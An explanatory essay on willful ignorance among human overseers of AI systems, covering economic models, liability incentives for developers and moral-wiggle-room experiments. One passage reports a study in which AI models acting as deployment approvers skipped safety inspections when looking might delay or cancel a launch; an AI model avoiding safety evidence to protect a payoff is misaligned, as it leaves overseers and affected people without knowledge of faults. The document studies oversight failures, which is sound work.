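# Why human overseers of AI systems may choose not to look

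## What it means for an overseer not to look

Organizations that let artificial intelligence (AI) draft or make decisions often appoint an overseer, a person whose job is to check the system and who can stop or correct it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight depends on the overseer looking, which means obtaining available evidence that bears on the decision, for example by opening a log or ordering a test. Economists and psychologists have found that people who could easily learn whether their choice harms someone else often decline to find out, and that some decline because knowing would oblige them to act or leave them without an excuse. Overseers of AI may do the same, but this is hard to establish because an overseer may also leave a log unopened out of tiredness.

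Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims for medical equipment, and pays a reviewer a fee for every draft she approves. Each draft links to a log of the documents the system considered, which takes about twenty seconds to open. Occasionally the log shows that the system overlooked a doctor's letter, and the reviewer then has to return the claim, write up the fault and go without the fee. If she doesn't open the log, she approves the draft, collects the fee, and can truthfully say that she noticed nothing wrong. The patient bears the consequences of any mistake and will probably never learn that there was a log.

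### Reviewers, approvers and monitors

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, describe overseers as people who watch the system, flag inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, override them, take over manual control, or stop the system and call in its developers. The term "overseer" usually refers to people who do this while a system is running. But someone also has to decide whether to release the system, and that person can refuse, so this decision is part of oversight too.

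A reviewer, like the one at the insurer, accepts, changes or rejects single outputs or actions of an AI system. She can usually check the underlying documents and the log, and sometimes an explanation, meaning information on which features of the case drove the system's prediction. If she finds a fault, she must reject or correct that item. She may also face a less welcome duty, because if the system missed a letter today, it may have missed letters in the drafts she approved last week, and someone ought to recheck those drafts. Not knowing about a fault saves her time and money. It also suits her employer, at least for a while, because it doesn't hold up claims.

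A deployment approver decides whether an organization may release or use a system. The evidence includes test results, audits and error rates for different groups of people, and much of it does not exist until the approver asks for it. Unlike the reviewer, the approver can therefore avoid evidence by not ordering a test, which leaves no unread report. *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* (Teichman, Talley and colleagues) lists preventing the creation of information among the ways to keep people ignorant, and gives the example of deciding not to collect data on race. An approver without such data will have trouble discovering that the system errs more often for one racial group. That discovery would mean a delay, an expensive repair or perhaps no launch, so the approver and everyone else with a stake in the launch date benefit from not making it. Some approvers may also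 dislike having their minds changed. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) cites research on managers who avoid hearing arguments against their provisional decisions, even when those arguments could save them from a mistake.

A monitor watches a system in use, through logs, alerts or reports. (An AI model that does this work is an AI monitor.) In one example from Ditz and colleagues, a patient talks to a chatbot for mental health support while a member of the oversight staff follows the exchange for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. The monitor may also receive complaints from users. A monitor who learns of a problem must act urgently, because the harm may already be under way. They have to step in or shut the system down, and then report to superiors who may not welcome the news. Opening an alert can also establish when the monitor learned of the problem.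 While the alert stays unopened, the monitor avoids these duties and the operator's service keeps running.

In all of these jobs, people above the overseer can gain more from ignorance than the overseer does. Teichman and colleagues write that a principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, may prefer not to know what the agent knows, to keep plausible deniability. They add that an organization can be deliberately ignorant as a whole even when some of its members know. So the person avoiding knowledge need not be the one reviewing the log. A manager who suspects that the drafts are faulty can make it unlikely that anyone will find out by setting a quota that leaves eight seconds for each claim, and the reviewers who then miss the faults are just rushed, not avoiding knowledge themselves.

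### Willful ignorance and what resembles it

Willful ignorance means declining available information because knowing it would bring a duty, guilt, blame or liability. The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland treats willful, affected, motivated and strategic ignorance as one concept and traces it back at least to Thomas Aquinas. Criminal courts have a doctrine of willful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it.

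In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, Lynch argues that the two are distinct psychological kinds. A self-deceiver may end up believing something false against the evidence, which is generally irrational. A willfully ignorant person suspects something and chooses not to confirm it, which may be quite shrewd. The reviewer at the insurer, for example, can leave the log closed without persuading herself that it is clean.

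Golman and colleagues set two conditions for what they call active avoidance of information. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. A reviewer who doesn't know about the log is therefore not avoiding it. We can apply the second condition by imagining that the log opened automatically beside every draft. A reviewer who had just been too busy to open it would glance at it and perhaps be glad of the help, while a willfully ignorant one would rather not see it.

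Most unread logs probably go unread because of inattention, which is the failure to look because of effort, fatigue, overload or trust, with no wish to stay ignorant. Trust can look much like evasion. An overseer who believes that the system is nearly always right expects to find nothing in the log. If that belief is mistaken, the overseer misses faults and would be dismayed to learn of them. An overseer may also sensibly save effort by looking where faults are likely or serious and skipping the rest. Golman and colleagues don't count this as active avoidance, because attention spent in one place is unavailable elsewhere, so getting the information would have meant giving up something else.

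This distinction fits the four conditions for effective oversight that Ditz and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and of what their interventions will do; causal power, so that an intervention changes something; self-control, which fatigue can impair; and fitting intentions, meaning a motivation to do the job for the right reasons. A tired monitor falls short in self-control, while a willfully ignorant one falls short in intentions. Poor working conditions can wear down motivation too, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp. An overseer who has stopped caring what is in the log is still inattentive under the definition above, even though this reflects badly on her, because she does not object to knowing.

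The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel have mapped the wider family to which willful ignorance belongs. They call it deliberate ignorance and define it, in the wording that Teichman and colleagues adopt, as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information." Their 2016 article *Homo Ignorans* sorts cases by what the ignorance does for the person:

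- It can regulate emotions and prevent regret. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, which Golman and colleagues cite, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never returned for the result, and 23 percent of these said that they were afraid of it.
- It can preserve suspense, as for someone who avoids the score of a match they mean to watch later.
- It can protect performance. A student with exam nerves may do worse after confirming them with a bad practice test.
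- It can be strategic, as when an executive stays uninformed in order to avoid responsibility.
- It can secure impartiality, as when a journal editor hides an author's name from the people who judge the manuscript.
- It can keep the amount of information manageable.

An overseer's willful ignorance is only one kind of deliberate ignorance. It can serve an emotional purpose, when the overseer fears guilt, or a strategic one, when the overseer fears blame or liability. Other kinds of deliberate ignorance may be good practice. A hospital might ask a radiologist to read a scan before seeing the AI system's reading, and a radiologist who agrees is choosing not to know something for the patient's sake. Similarly, a reviewer who consciously decides to open logs only for large claims is deliberately ignorant of the small ones, but she may be doing her job well. The test for willful ignorance is therefore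 whether the person was avoiding the consequences of knowing, not whether the choice was conscious.

### A test for motive

Suppose the reviewer at the insurer did not open the log for a claim where the system had missed a letter. She may have suspected a fault and not wanted to be the one who found it. It may have been her hundred-and-fiftieth claim of the day. She may have opened thirty logs that week, found nothing and concluded that the system was sound. Or she may have thought the claim was worth too little to spend twenty seconds on. The unopened log is consistent with all four explanations, and asking her may not help, because all but the first are respectable and she may believe them herself. Golman and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an expensive medical test. A person who goes without it may be avoiding the expense, the result or both, and may even use the expense to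 justify a decision made for other reasons.

Identifying willful ignorance requires comparing cases to see whether people avoid information more when its moral or legal consequences are greater but the effort of getting it is the same. A study by Ganguly and Tasoff, which Golman and colleagues review, makes a similar comparison, although the consequences in it were personal. Participants could learn whether they carried either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus. Sixteen percent did so for the second, which causes a sexually transmitted disease and which most participants considered more serious. Since the price was the same for both, it cannot explain the difference.

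The insurer could run a version of this by randomly dividing its reviewers into two groups. In one, any fault a reviewer finds goes straight to a specialist, and the reviewer keeps the fee. In the other, the reviewer has to return the claim and is named as the person responsible for it. Checking the log takes twenty seconds and helps the patient equally in both groups. Random assignment should also make fatigue, workload and trust about equal. If the second group opens fewer logs, the burden of knowing is the likely reason.

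Researchers can also test a motive for not looking by removing it. Exley and Kessler (2023) did this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, using the moral wiggle room experiment of 2007, in which people can act selfishly without finding out whether it hurts someone else. Across six studies, 62 to 73 percent of subjects did not find out, although doing so was free. In the control condition, the money that would have gone to the decision maker went to another participant, so there was no selfish choice to excuse. The information and its timing stayed the same, and 41 to 56 percent still did not look. By this comparison, the wish to appear unselfish to oneself or to others accounted for only 14 to 34 percent of the avoidance. The rest may come from causes such as laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of bad news. An older method, which compares the rate of avoidance with the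 rate of selfishness among people who know the facts, would have put the share due to image concerns about twice as high.

The players were anonymous strangers, most of them online, playing for small sums, and Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages. An overseer who fears a lawsuit may have a much stronger reason not to know. Still, anyone who assumed that every failure to look was willful ignorance would have been wrong most of the time, even in a game that gives players an easy excuse to be selfish.

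*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) varied both the effort of looking and the burden of knowing in one experiment. AI models acted as deployment approvers and could inspect safety evidence before deciding. A successful launch earned 100 points, and a failure after launch lost 150. When inspection was free and created no duty, all four models inspected every time. Deducting 60 points for inspecting cut the rate to between 18 and 72 percent, depending on the model. In another condition, inspection was free but created a duty to fix any problems it revealed, which could delay or cancel the project. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 90 percent and o3 to 40 percent. With the duty alone and no threat of cancellation, Sonnet inspected 96 percent of the time and o3 86 percent.

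Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly avoiding losses and threats to the payoff, and that the duty to act deterred them little. This seems right for three of the models. o3 is harder to classify, because a human approver would find the duty unwelcome in large part because it could mean losing the launch. The classification depends largely on what triggers that loss. If asking for the evidence is enough to put the project at risk, the risk is a penalty for looking, like the 60 points, but if only a bad finding does so, the risk is a consequence of knowing. Because the subjects were AI models, the results don't show how often people behave this way, but the experimental design can be applied to people.

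The same experiment shows how the test can miss willful ignorance. In it, o3 inspected in 15 percent of runs when the possible fault was negligible and in 89 percent when it was severe. A conscientious person would presumably also inspect more often as the stakes rose. More serious harm to others gives an overseer a stronger reason to look, but also more to dread from looking. If the first effect is stronger, the rate of looking will rise even if some people are choosing not to know. An increase in avoidance is therefore good evidence of willful ignorance, but the lack of an increase does not rule it out. A cleaner test holds the harm constant and varies only how knowing about it would affect the overseer.

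## Economic models of when it pays not to know

In standard economic theory, free information can never hurt a decision maker who cares only about outcomes, because she can still do whatever she would have done without it.

Suppose a hospital manager has to approve or reject an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Approving it earns her a bonus worth 10. The system has a serious fault with probability 0.3, and she can find out whether it does by reading a test report. She also cares about patients, and counts the harm from approving a faulty system as a loss of 15. If she approves without reading, she can expect 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5. If she reads the report first, she approves only a sound system and can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. Reading is therefore worth 1.5 to her. If she counted the harm as only 4, she would approve even a faulty system, so reading would leave her no better or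 worse off.

This reasoning assumes that the approver doesn't mind what her choice reveals about her, that looking takes no effort, and that nobody, such as a court or a customer, will treat her or her employer worse for having known. These assumptions may fail for overseers of AI. Economists have modeled what happens when each one fails, and in every case some people do better by not looking.

### Protecting a self-image

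Many people who would give up money rather than knowingly hurt someone still decline to find out whether they are hurting someone. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this by people's wish to think well of themselves. (The published version is *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017).)

In their model, a person can take an action that costs her c and may do others some good. With a known probability the good is w, which is larger than c, and otherwise it is zero. For the hospital approver, the action is rejecting the system, c is the lost bonus, and w is the harm that patients escape. She first decides whether to find out which case she is in, and then whether to act. Her utility is

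a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ].

In this formula, a is 1 if she acts and 0 if she doesn't, W is the good that acting does, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about that good. I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her image: E[θ] is the altruism an observer would infer from what she did and what she knew at the time, and μ is how much she cares about her image. Grossman and van der Weele mainly have in mind the approver herself as the observer, though it could be another person. She cannot fully recall or inspect her own motives, so she judges them by her conduct. Some people in the model are purely selfish and don't care about their image either.

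If harm is likely enough and looking is little or no trouble, the model has an equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating) that divides people with an image to protect at some level of altruism. People above that level look, and act if acting would help, while those below it do neither. Not looking works as an excuse even though the observer can see that the ignorance was deliberate. Someone who learns of the harm and goes ahead anyway gets the worst possible image, because only the purely selfish do that, whereas some of the people who don't look would have done the right thing had they known. An approver just below the dividing line can correctly believe that she is one of them.

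A simplified example with invented numbers shows when the excuse is worth using. Suppose the bonus for approving is still B = 10 and the chance of a fault is still q = 0.3, but the approver doesn't care about patients as such. She feels guilt of g = 15 if she approves a system she knows is faulty, and a milder discomfort, s, if she approves without looking.

- If she doesn't look, she approves and gets B − s.
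- If she looks and the system is sound, she approves and gets B.
- If she looks and finds a fault, she can approve and get B − g, which is −5, or reject and get nothing. She rejects.

Looking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her and not looking is worth 10 − s, so she leaves the report unread whenever s is below 3. For other numbers, she doesn't look when

s < q × min(B, g),

where min(B, g) is the smaller of the bonus and the guilt. This is what bad news would cost her, because once she knows of a fault she will either give up the bonus or bear the guilt, whichever is cheaper.

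The temptation not to look therefore grows with the likelihood of a fault. At q = 0.05, the approver reads the report if her discomfort at not reading it exceeds 0.5, but at q = 0.6 it must exceed 6. An approver who has heard worrying things from the engineers has much more to fear from the report than one who thinks the system is probably fine, although hers is the report that most needs reading. This assumes that s stays the same. If the rumors also make her feel worse about not reading, s rises along with q, and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

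The example also suggests that a stronger conscience about known faults may achieve nothing by itself. Suppose s is 2. With guilt of only 5, the approver would read the report and approve even a faulty system. With guilt of 15, she would refuse to approve a system she knew to be faulty, so she approves the system without reading the report, and patients still get it if it is faulty. A hospital that keeps telling its approvers how terrible it is to launch a known hazard, but never mentions unread reports, raises g but not s.

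Concern for the patients does more to make the approver look. If harm to them lowers her payoff by d whether or not she knows about it, the threshold falls to q × min(B − d, g), and once d exceeds the bonus she always looks. An approver with d that high corresponds to the people above the dividing line in the full model.

Grossman and van der Weele's model has another equilibrium, in which nobody with an image to protect stays ignorant as long as looking takes little effort. In this equilibrium, the observer thinks worse of people who didn't look than of people who knowingly did harm. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will reach, and Grossman and van der Weele call this an empirical question. In an organization with overseers, what colleagues think of leaving a report unread could therefore matter as much as the overseers' character.

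The model also implies that people can behave more selfishly when they have the option of not looking than when everyone is told the facts. If everybody knows about the harm, going ahead marks a person as selfish, and some half-hearted altruists do the right thing to avoid this. If looking is optional, some purely selfish people will look because they are curious. Having looked is then weaker evidence of good character, so some of the half-hearted altruists do not look. Grossman and van der Weele prove that this can happen when people care enough about their image and the share of purely selfish people is neither too small nor too large.

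If people cared only about outcomes, nobody would pay to know less. In one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments, 12 percent of participants gave up €0.50 to avoid learning how their choice would affect another player. This supports the self-image model, but only 33 people took part in that condition, so the true share could plausibly be from 4 to 28 percent.

### Checking a system that is almost always right

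The reviewer at the insurer may be willing to know what is in the logs but still leave them unopened, because opening them is work and nearly all of them are clean. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the problem this creates for employers, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable the AI system, the more it costs to pay people to check it properly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes the argument, and a special case of its model shows how it works.

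The AI system gets a draft wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and she catches and corrects a wrong draft with probability e. Effort costs her e²/2, so each additional bit of care costs more than the last. Her employer cannot observe her effort and pays her a reward R for every draft that turns out to be correct. A draft leaves her desk wrong only if the AI made an error and she missed it, which has probability p(1 − e). Her expected payoff per draft is therefore

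R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and costs her e at the margin. She stops where the two are equal, at

e = Rp.

Because the AI is usually right, the reviewer would earn most of the reward without any effort. To get an effort of 0.5 from her, the employer has to set R = 5 when p = 0.1, but R = 500 when p = 0.001. Her expected pay per draft rises from 4.75 to almost 500, although the effort costs her only 0.125 in both cases. She catches half of the errors either way, but that means one draft in 20 when p = 0.1 and one in 2,000 when p = 0.001. The employer therefore pays 95 for each error caught in the first case and about a million in the second.

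Few employers would pay this, and often they would be right not to. When p is 0.001, an effort of 0.5 costs 0.125 per draft and catches one error per 2,000 drafts, so it is worth its cost to society only if a missed error does at least 250 in damage. For small insurance claims, a reviewer who skims the output of a very accurate system may be doing what a sensible planner would want. The paradox is a problem when errors are rare but very harmful, for example when a wrongly refused claim leaves a patient without a ventilator.

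According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational employer might respond by delaying the adoption of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The formula shows why the last option can make sense. Suppose the reward stays at 5. If the AI errs 20 percent of the time, the reviewer makes a full effort and no errors get through. If it errs 10 percent of the time, she makes half the effort, and 5 percent of drafts go out with errors. If the AI improves much further, the final error rate comes back down, to about 0.1 percent at p = 0.001, but by then she catches only one error in 200.

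It helps a great deal if the reviewer knows where the AI is weak. Suppose that all the errors fall in an identifiable 1 percent of the drafts, where the error rate is 10 percent. The overall error rate is still 0.001, but a reward of 5 on those drafts alone produces an effort of 0.5 on them, at an average cost of about 0.05 per draft instead of 500. Bastani and Cachon therefore advise companies to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar view from an experiment in which people reduced their effort when the AI was confident. The best policy they found automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. Making checking easier also helps, as Cachon points out in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.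 In the model above, halving the cost of effort doubles the effort that the same reward produces.

Cleverer pay schemes may help less than hoped. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They also prove a more general result for every payment rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. Under any such rule, the expected payment to a risk-neutral reviewer must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, so it still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. But a logarithm grows slowly. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p increases a hundredfold while its logarithm only triples.

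These proofs assume that the reviewer is rational, knows the error rate and the payment rule, and cares only about money and effort. They also assume that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors, and that pay never falls as the number of correct outputs rises. The model leaves out professional pride, so a conscientious reviewer may well do better than it predicts.

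The model also assumes that pay cannot be negative, and its result depends heavily on this. If the insurer could fine the reviewer 500 for every wrong draft, she would choose an effort of 0.5 even at p = 0.001, and her fines would average only 0.25 per draft. But few people would take a job in which one missed error wipes out the pay for hundreds of drafts.

The proof of the general result also requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer that knows p and rewrites the rule as the AI improves can do much better. For instance, at p = 0.001 it could offer 824 for a batch of 1,000 drafts if all of them are correct, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would earn the bonus about 61 percent of the time, at an average cost to the employer of 0.50 per draft. However, she could lose everything over a single miss,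 and the employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 drafts were correct, which could mean reviewing them all a second time. Much of the practical difficulty therefore lies in learning afterwards which drafts were wrong. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors, which are known faults that the employer has placed among the drafts. The reward for effort then depends on how many faults the employer plants, not on p.

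Reviewers may also misjudge the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time among projects. When workers overrate the AI, they reduce their effort too much, and a more capable AI can then make the combined performance worse. When they underrate it, performance still improves with better AI, but more slowly. Overrating the AI can also worsen results in the simple model of the reviewer. Let R be 5, and suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 8 percent but she believes it has fallen to 2 percent. Her effort drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises from 5 to 7.2 percent. She may not discover her mistake, because she checks too rarely to see many errors. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise machines may fail to learn whether the machine is better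 than they are, partly for a similar reason.

Workers may stop checking an AI's output suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, giving it to an AI and checking the result, and giving it to an AI without checking. In this model, a tiny change in a worker's skill at checking or in the AI's ability can make the worker switch from one option to another, so an employer might see no warning before checking stops. These workers are fully rational and have accurate beliefs about the AI, so better training in how far to trust it would not solve the problem.

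Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. To get careful work, a company must offer a bonus at least as large as the difference in effort cost divided by the chance that passable work fails. AI widens that difference and so raises the bonus. The company may instead turn the position into a low-paid job that requires only passable work, even when careful work would create more total value. An insurer that did this would still employ people as reviewers but would no longer pay them to look.

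The reviewer in these models would look if looking took no effort, so her failure to look is inattention rather than willful ignorance. In the effort model she looks more closely when faults are common, because e = Rp, but in the self-image model of willful ignorance she becomes more tempted to look away. With a fault rate of 0.001 and a bonus of 10, the self-image threshold is only 0.01, so almost any discomfort would make her look if looking took no effort. Unread logs are therefore more likely to reflect inattention when everyone considers the system reliable, and willful ignorance is a more likely explanation when the overseer had reason to expect bad news.

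### Companies that would rather not test

A company can be worse off for knowing about a fault, even if nobody in it feels guilty and testing is free, because courts and customers may respond to what it knew. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from launching an AI system. There is a 20 percent chance that the system has a fault that would do $80 million of harm to other people. A free test would reveal the fault, and repairing it would cost $30 million. If the company launches a faulty system without testing it, victims have trouble proving what caused their injuries, and the company pays $20 million on average. If it launches the system knowing about the fault, victims can use its records to prove their case, the court adds punitive damages on top of compensation, and the company pays $160 million.

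Without the test, the company can expect $96 million (100 − 0.2 × 20). With the test, it can expect $94 million (100 − 0.2 × 30), because if it found the fault, it would pay $30 million for the repair rather than pay $160 million later. The test is free, but taking it would leave the company $2 million worse off on average. The company therefore skips it, although a $30 million repair could have prevented $80 million of harm.

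The decision changes with the liability, as the table shows (all amounts are in millions of dollars).

| Liability if the company did not know | Liability if it knew | Expected profit without the test | Expected profit with the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 96 | 94 | No test, and any fault remains |
| 160 | 160 | 68 | 94 | Test, and repair of any fault |
| 80 | 80 | 84 | 94 | Test, and repair of any fault |
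| 20 | 20 | 96 | 96 | Indifferent about testing, and any fault remains |

The company would run the test if it were liable for $160 million whether or not it knew about the fault. Any liability without knowledge above $30 million, the cost of the repair, would be enough. Lowering the liability for known faults to $20 million would also remove the reason to avoid the test, but the company would then launch the system with the fault. Safe harbors, which protect those who search for and report faults from some liability, must therefore still leave companies a reason to make repairs. As in the self-image model, the company is more tempted to avoid the test when it thinks a fault is more likely. If the chance of a fault were 50 percent, the free test would cost the company $5 million on average instead of $2 million.

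*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes how liability rules affect what people find out about the risks they create. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Because it bears the full cost of its ignorance, it seeks information whenever doing so is worthwhile for society. This corresponds to the case in which the company owes $80 million either way.

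The result depends on victims being able to prove their case just as well when the company has not looked. American law can hold a company responsible for its employees' crimes, and in 1994 the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that the company's own monitoring can supply the evidence against it. A company that watches its employees more closely may deter some crimes, but it also makes the state more likely to learn of the rest. If the second effect is larger, heavier penalties lead the company to watch less.

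Customers can have a similar influence, and a duty to disclose test results may make matters worse. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984; journal version 1985), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who decide whether to test their own products. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a good product and 40 for a bad one, and half of the products are good. If sellers must publish every result, a seller who publishes nothing has evidently not tested, so buyers offer the average price of 70. Testing would bring in 100 or 40, which also averages 70, so even a small testing fee is a reason not to test. If publication is voluntary, a silent seller may be hiding a bad result. Suspicious buyers then offer only 40, so the seller tests to have something to show them. This only works if buyers know that a test was possible and draw the right conclusion from silence, and many users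 of AI systems probably don't. Sellers may also choose tests that reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the liability argument to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort suits, in which injured people seek compensation, discourages developers from investigating risks and from disclosing what they find. Test records could give plaintiffs evidence that the model caused the injury. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company that has found a worrying result has similar reasons not to weigh it carefully or follow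 it up. In the 1990s, legal scholars described the same incentives among makers of toxic chemicals.

Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. Ramakrishnan also sees no AI equivalent of the rules that let regulators demand tests from makers of cars and chemicals, but mentions recent laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

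Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Known faults would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Victims would also still have to prove that the product caused the harm, and evidence of causation would be even more damaging to a company because carelessness would no longer be in dispute. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers do with it. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will often be unable to show that the attackers used that model. The riskier kind of release therefore leaves less evidence. Under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, a court might at least hold the choice of release against the developer. No company could pay the damages for the very largest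 harms, whether or not it knew about the danger.

The main counterargument is that the law and the market also reward companies for looking. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that a developer who takes precautions is less likely to cause an injury and less likely to lose in court if one occurs. Courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer who skips a test that others run may be more likely to be held liable. Reputation may matter even more, since Ramakrishnan cites several studies which found that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they have to pay. But reputation can also discourage testing if customers punish a company for the faults it discloses and never hear about the ones it didn't look for.

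Early lawsuits over chatbots give this counterargument some support. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that it had been careless in squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI defended itself by saying that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health.

In the numerical example, a company would test if courts made companies that had not tested pay for the full $80 million of harm in more than three cases out of eight, because its expected liability without testing would then exceed the $30 million cost of a repair. Neither Ramakrishnan's article nor the economic models measure how often courts do this, or how many tests AI companies have skipped for fear of liability. Courts can most easily fault a company for leaving out a test that its competitors run. They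 have less basis for finding fault when a risk is new and no company tests for it, so a developer is probably least likely to be held liable for staying ignorant of such a risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone could overcome the problem, and concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

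## Laboratory experiments on avoiding information about harm to others

Researchers have put thousands of people in a much simpler version of the insurance reviewer's position, a two-player game with a few dollars at stake. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the game in 2007 and coined the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty about consequences that lets people act selfishly and still seem fair to themselves or others.

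### The choice between $6 and $5

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which one participant decided how much both players would earn. Option A paid the decider $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid them $5 each. They played only once and never learned whom they had played with, so the decider had no reputation to protect. Even so, 74 percent of deciders gave up $1 by choosing B.

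Other participants played a version in which the decider's payoffs were the same, but the other player's payoffs depended on which of two equally likely situations applied.

| | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the decider, $1 for the other player | $6 for the decider, $5 for the other player |
| Option B | $5 for the decider, $5 for the other player | $5 for the decider, $1 for the other player |

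Deciders could click a button, at no cost, to find out which situation applied, but 44 percent did not. Of these, 86 percent took option A, although they knew it had an even chance of leaving the other player with $1. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25 percent took A. Overall, 63 percent made the selfish choice in the hidden version, compared with 26 percent when the payoffs were visible from the start (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2025, *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*).

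This is hard to explain if people care only about how the money ends up divided. Anyone willing to give up $1 so that the other player gets $4 more should want to know whether the sacrifice would help, since half the time it would hurt the other player.

If the decider did not click, either option would give the other player $3 on average. Option A was then the sensible choice, because it paid the decider $1 more at no expected cost to anyone. A decider who clicked and always did what was better for the other player would have given them $5 every time and lost only 50 cents on average. The harm came from not clicking, and choosing option A afterwards did not add to it. Similarly, once the reviewer at the insurer has decided to leave the log closed, it is quite reasonable for her to approve a draft from a system that is usually right.

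Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people have only an "illusory preference for fairness". Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest instead that some people may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only if they know it will help. These people would not be avoiding information to have an excuse, because they would not think they were doing anything wrong. An overseer might similarly believe that she must act on faults she learns of but has no duty to look for them.

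### How often people avoid the information

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the original result in a double-blind version of the experiment, in which not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected results from 14 published articles that used the game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45 percent) did not find out how their choice would affect the other player. The median rate was 44 percent, the same as in the original experiment, but individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent.

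*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is the largest summary of these experiments. This meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 comparisons between experimental conditions, including variations on the original game. On average, 40 percent of participants avoided information that they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants had to ask for the information than when they received it automatically. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu reports that the underlying rates were 55 percent when participants saw the consequences from the start and 39 percent when they had to ask.

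### Indifference, excuses and distraction

Somebody who doesn't click may want an excuse to take the larger sum. They may also intend to take it whatever the button would reveal, which makes the information useless to them, or they may not be paying attention. The averages in the meta-analysis help separate these possibilities.

With the button, the share of altruistic choices fell from 55 percent to 39 percent, so about 16 people in every 100 would have been generous if they had seen the facts, but were not when they had to ask for them. The people who left the information hidden were therefore not all indifferent, since indifferent people would have taken the larger sum either way.

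Participants who clicked the button were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than those who saw the payoffs from the start, so kinder people were more likely to look. If distraction alone had led people to skip the button, they would have skipped it at random, and the two groups would have been equally generous. Vu takes the difference as evidence that some of the ignorance was willful.

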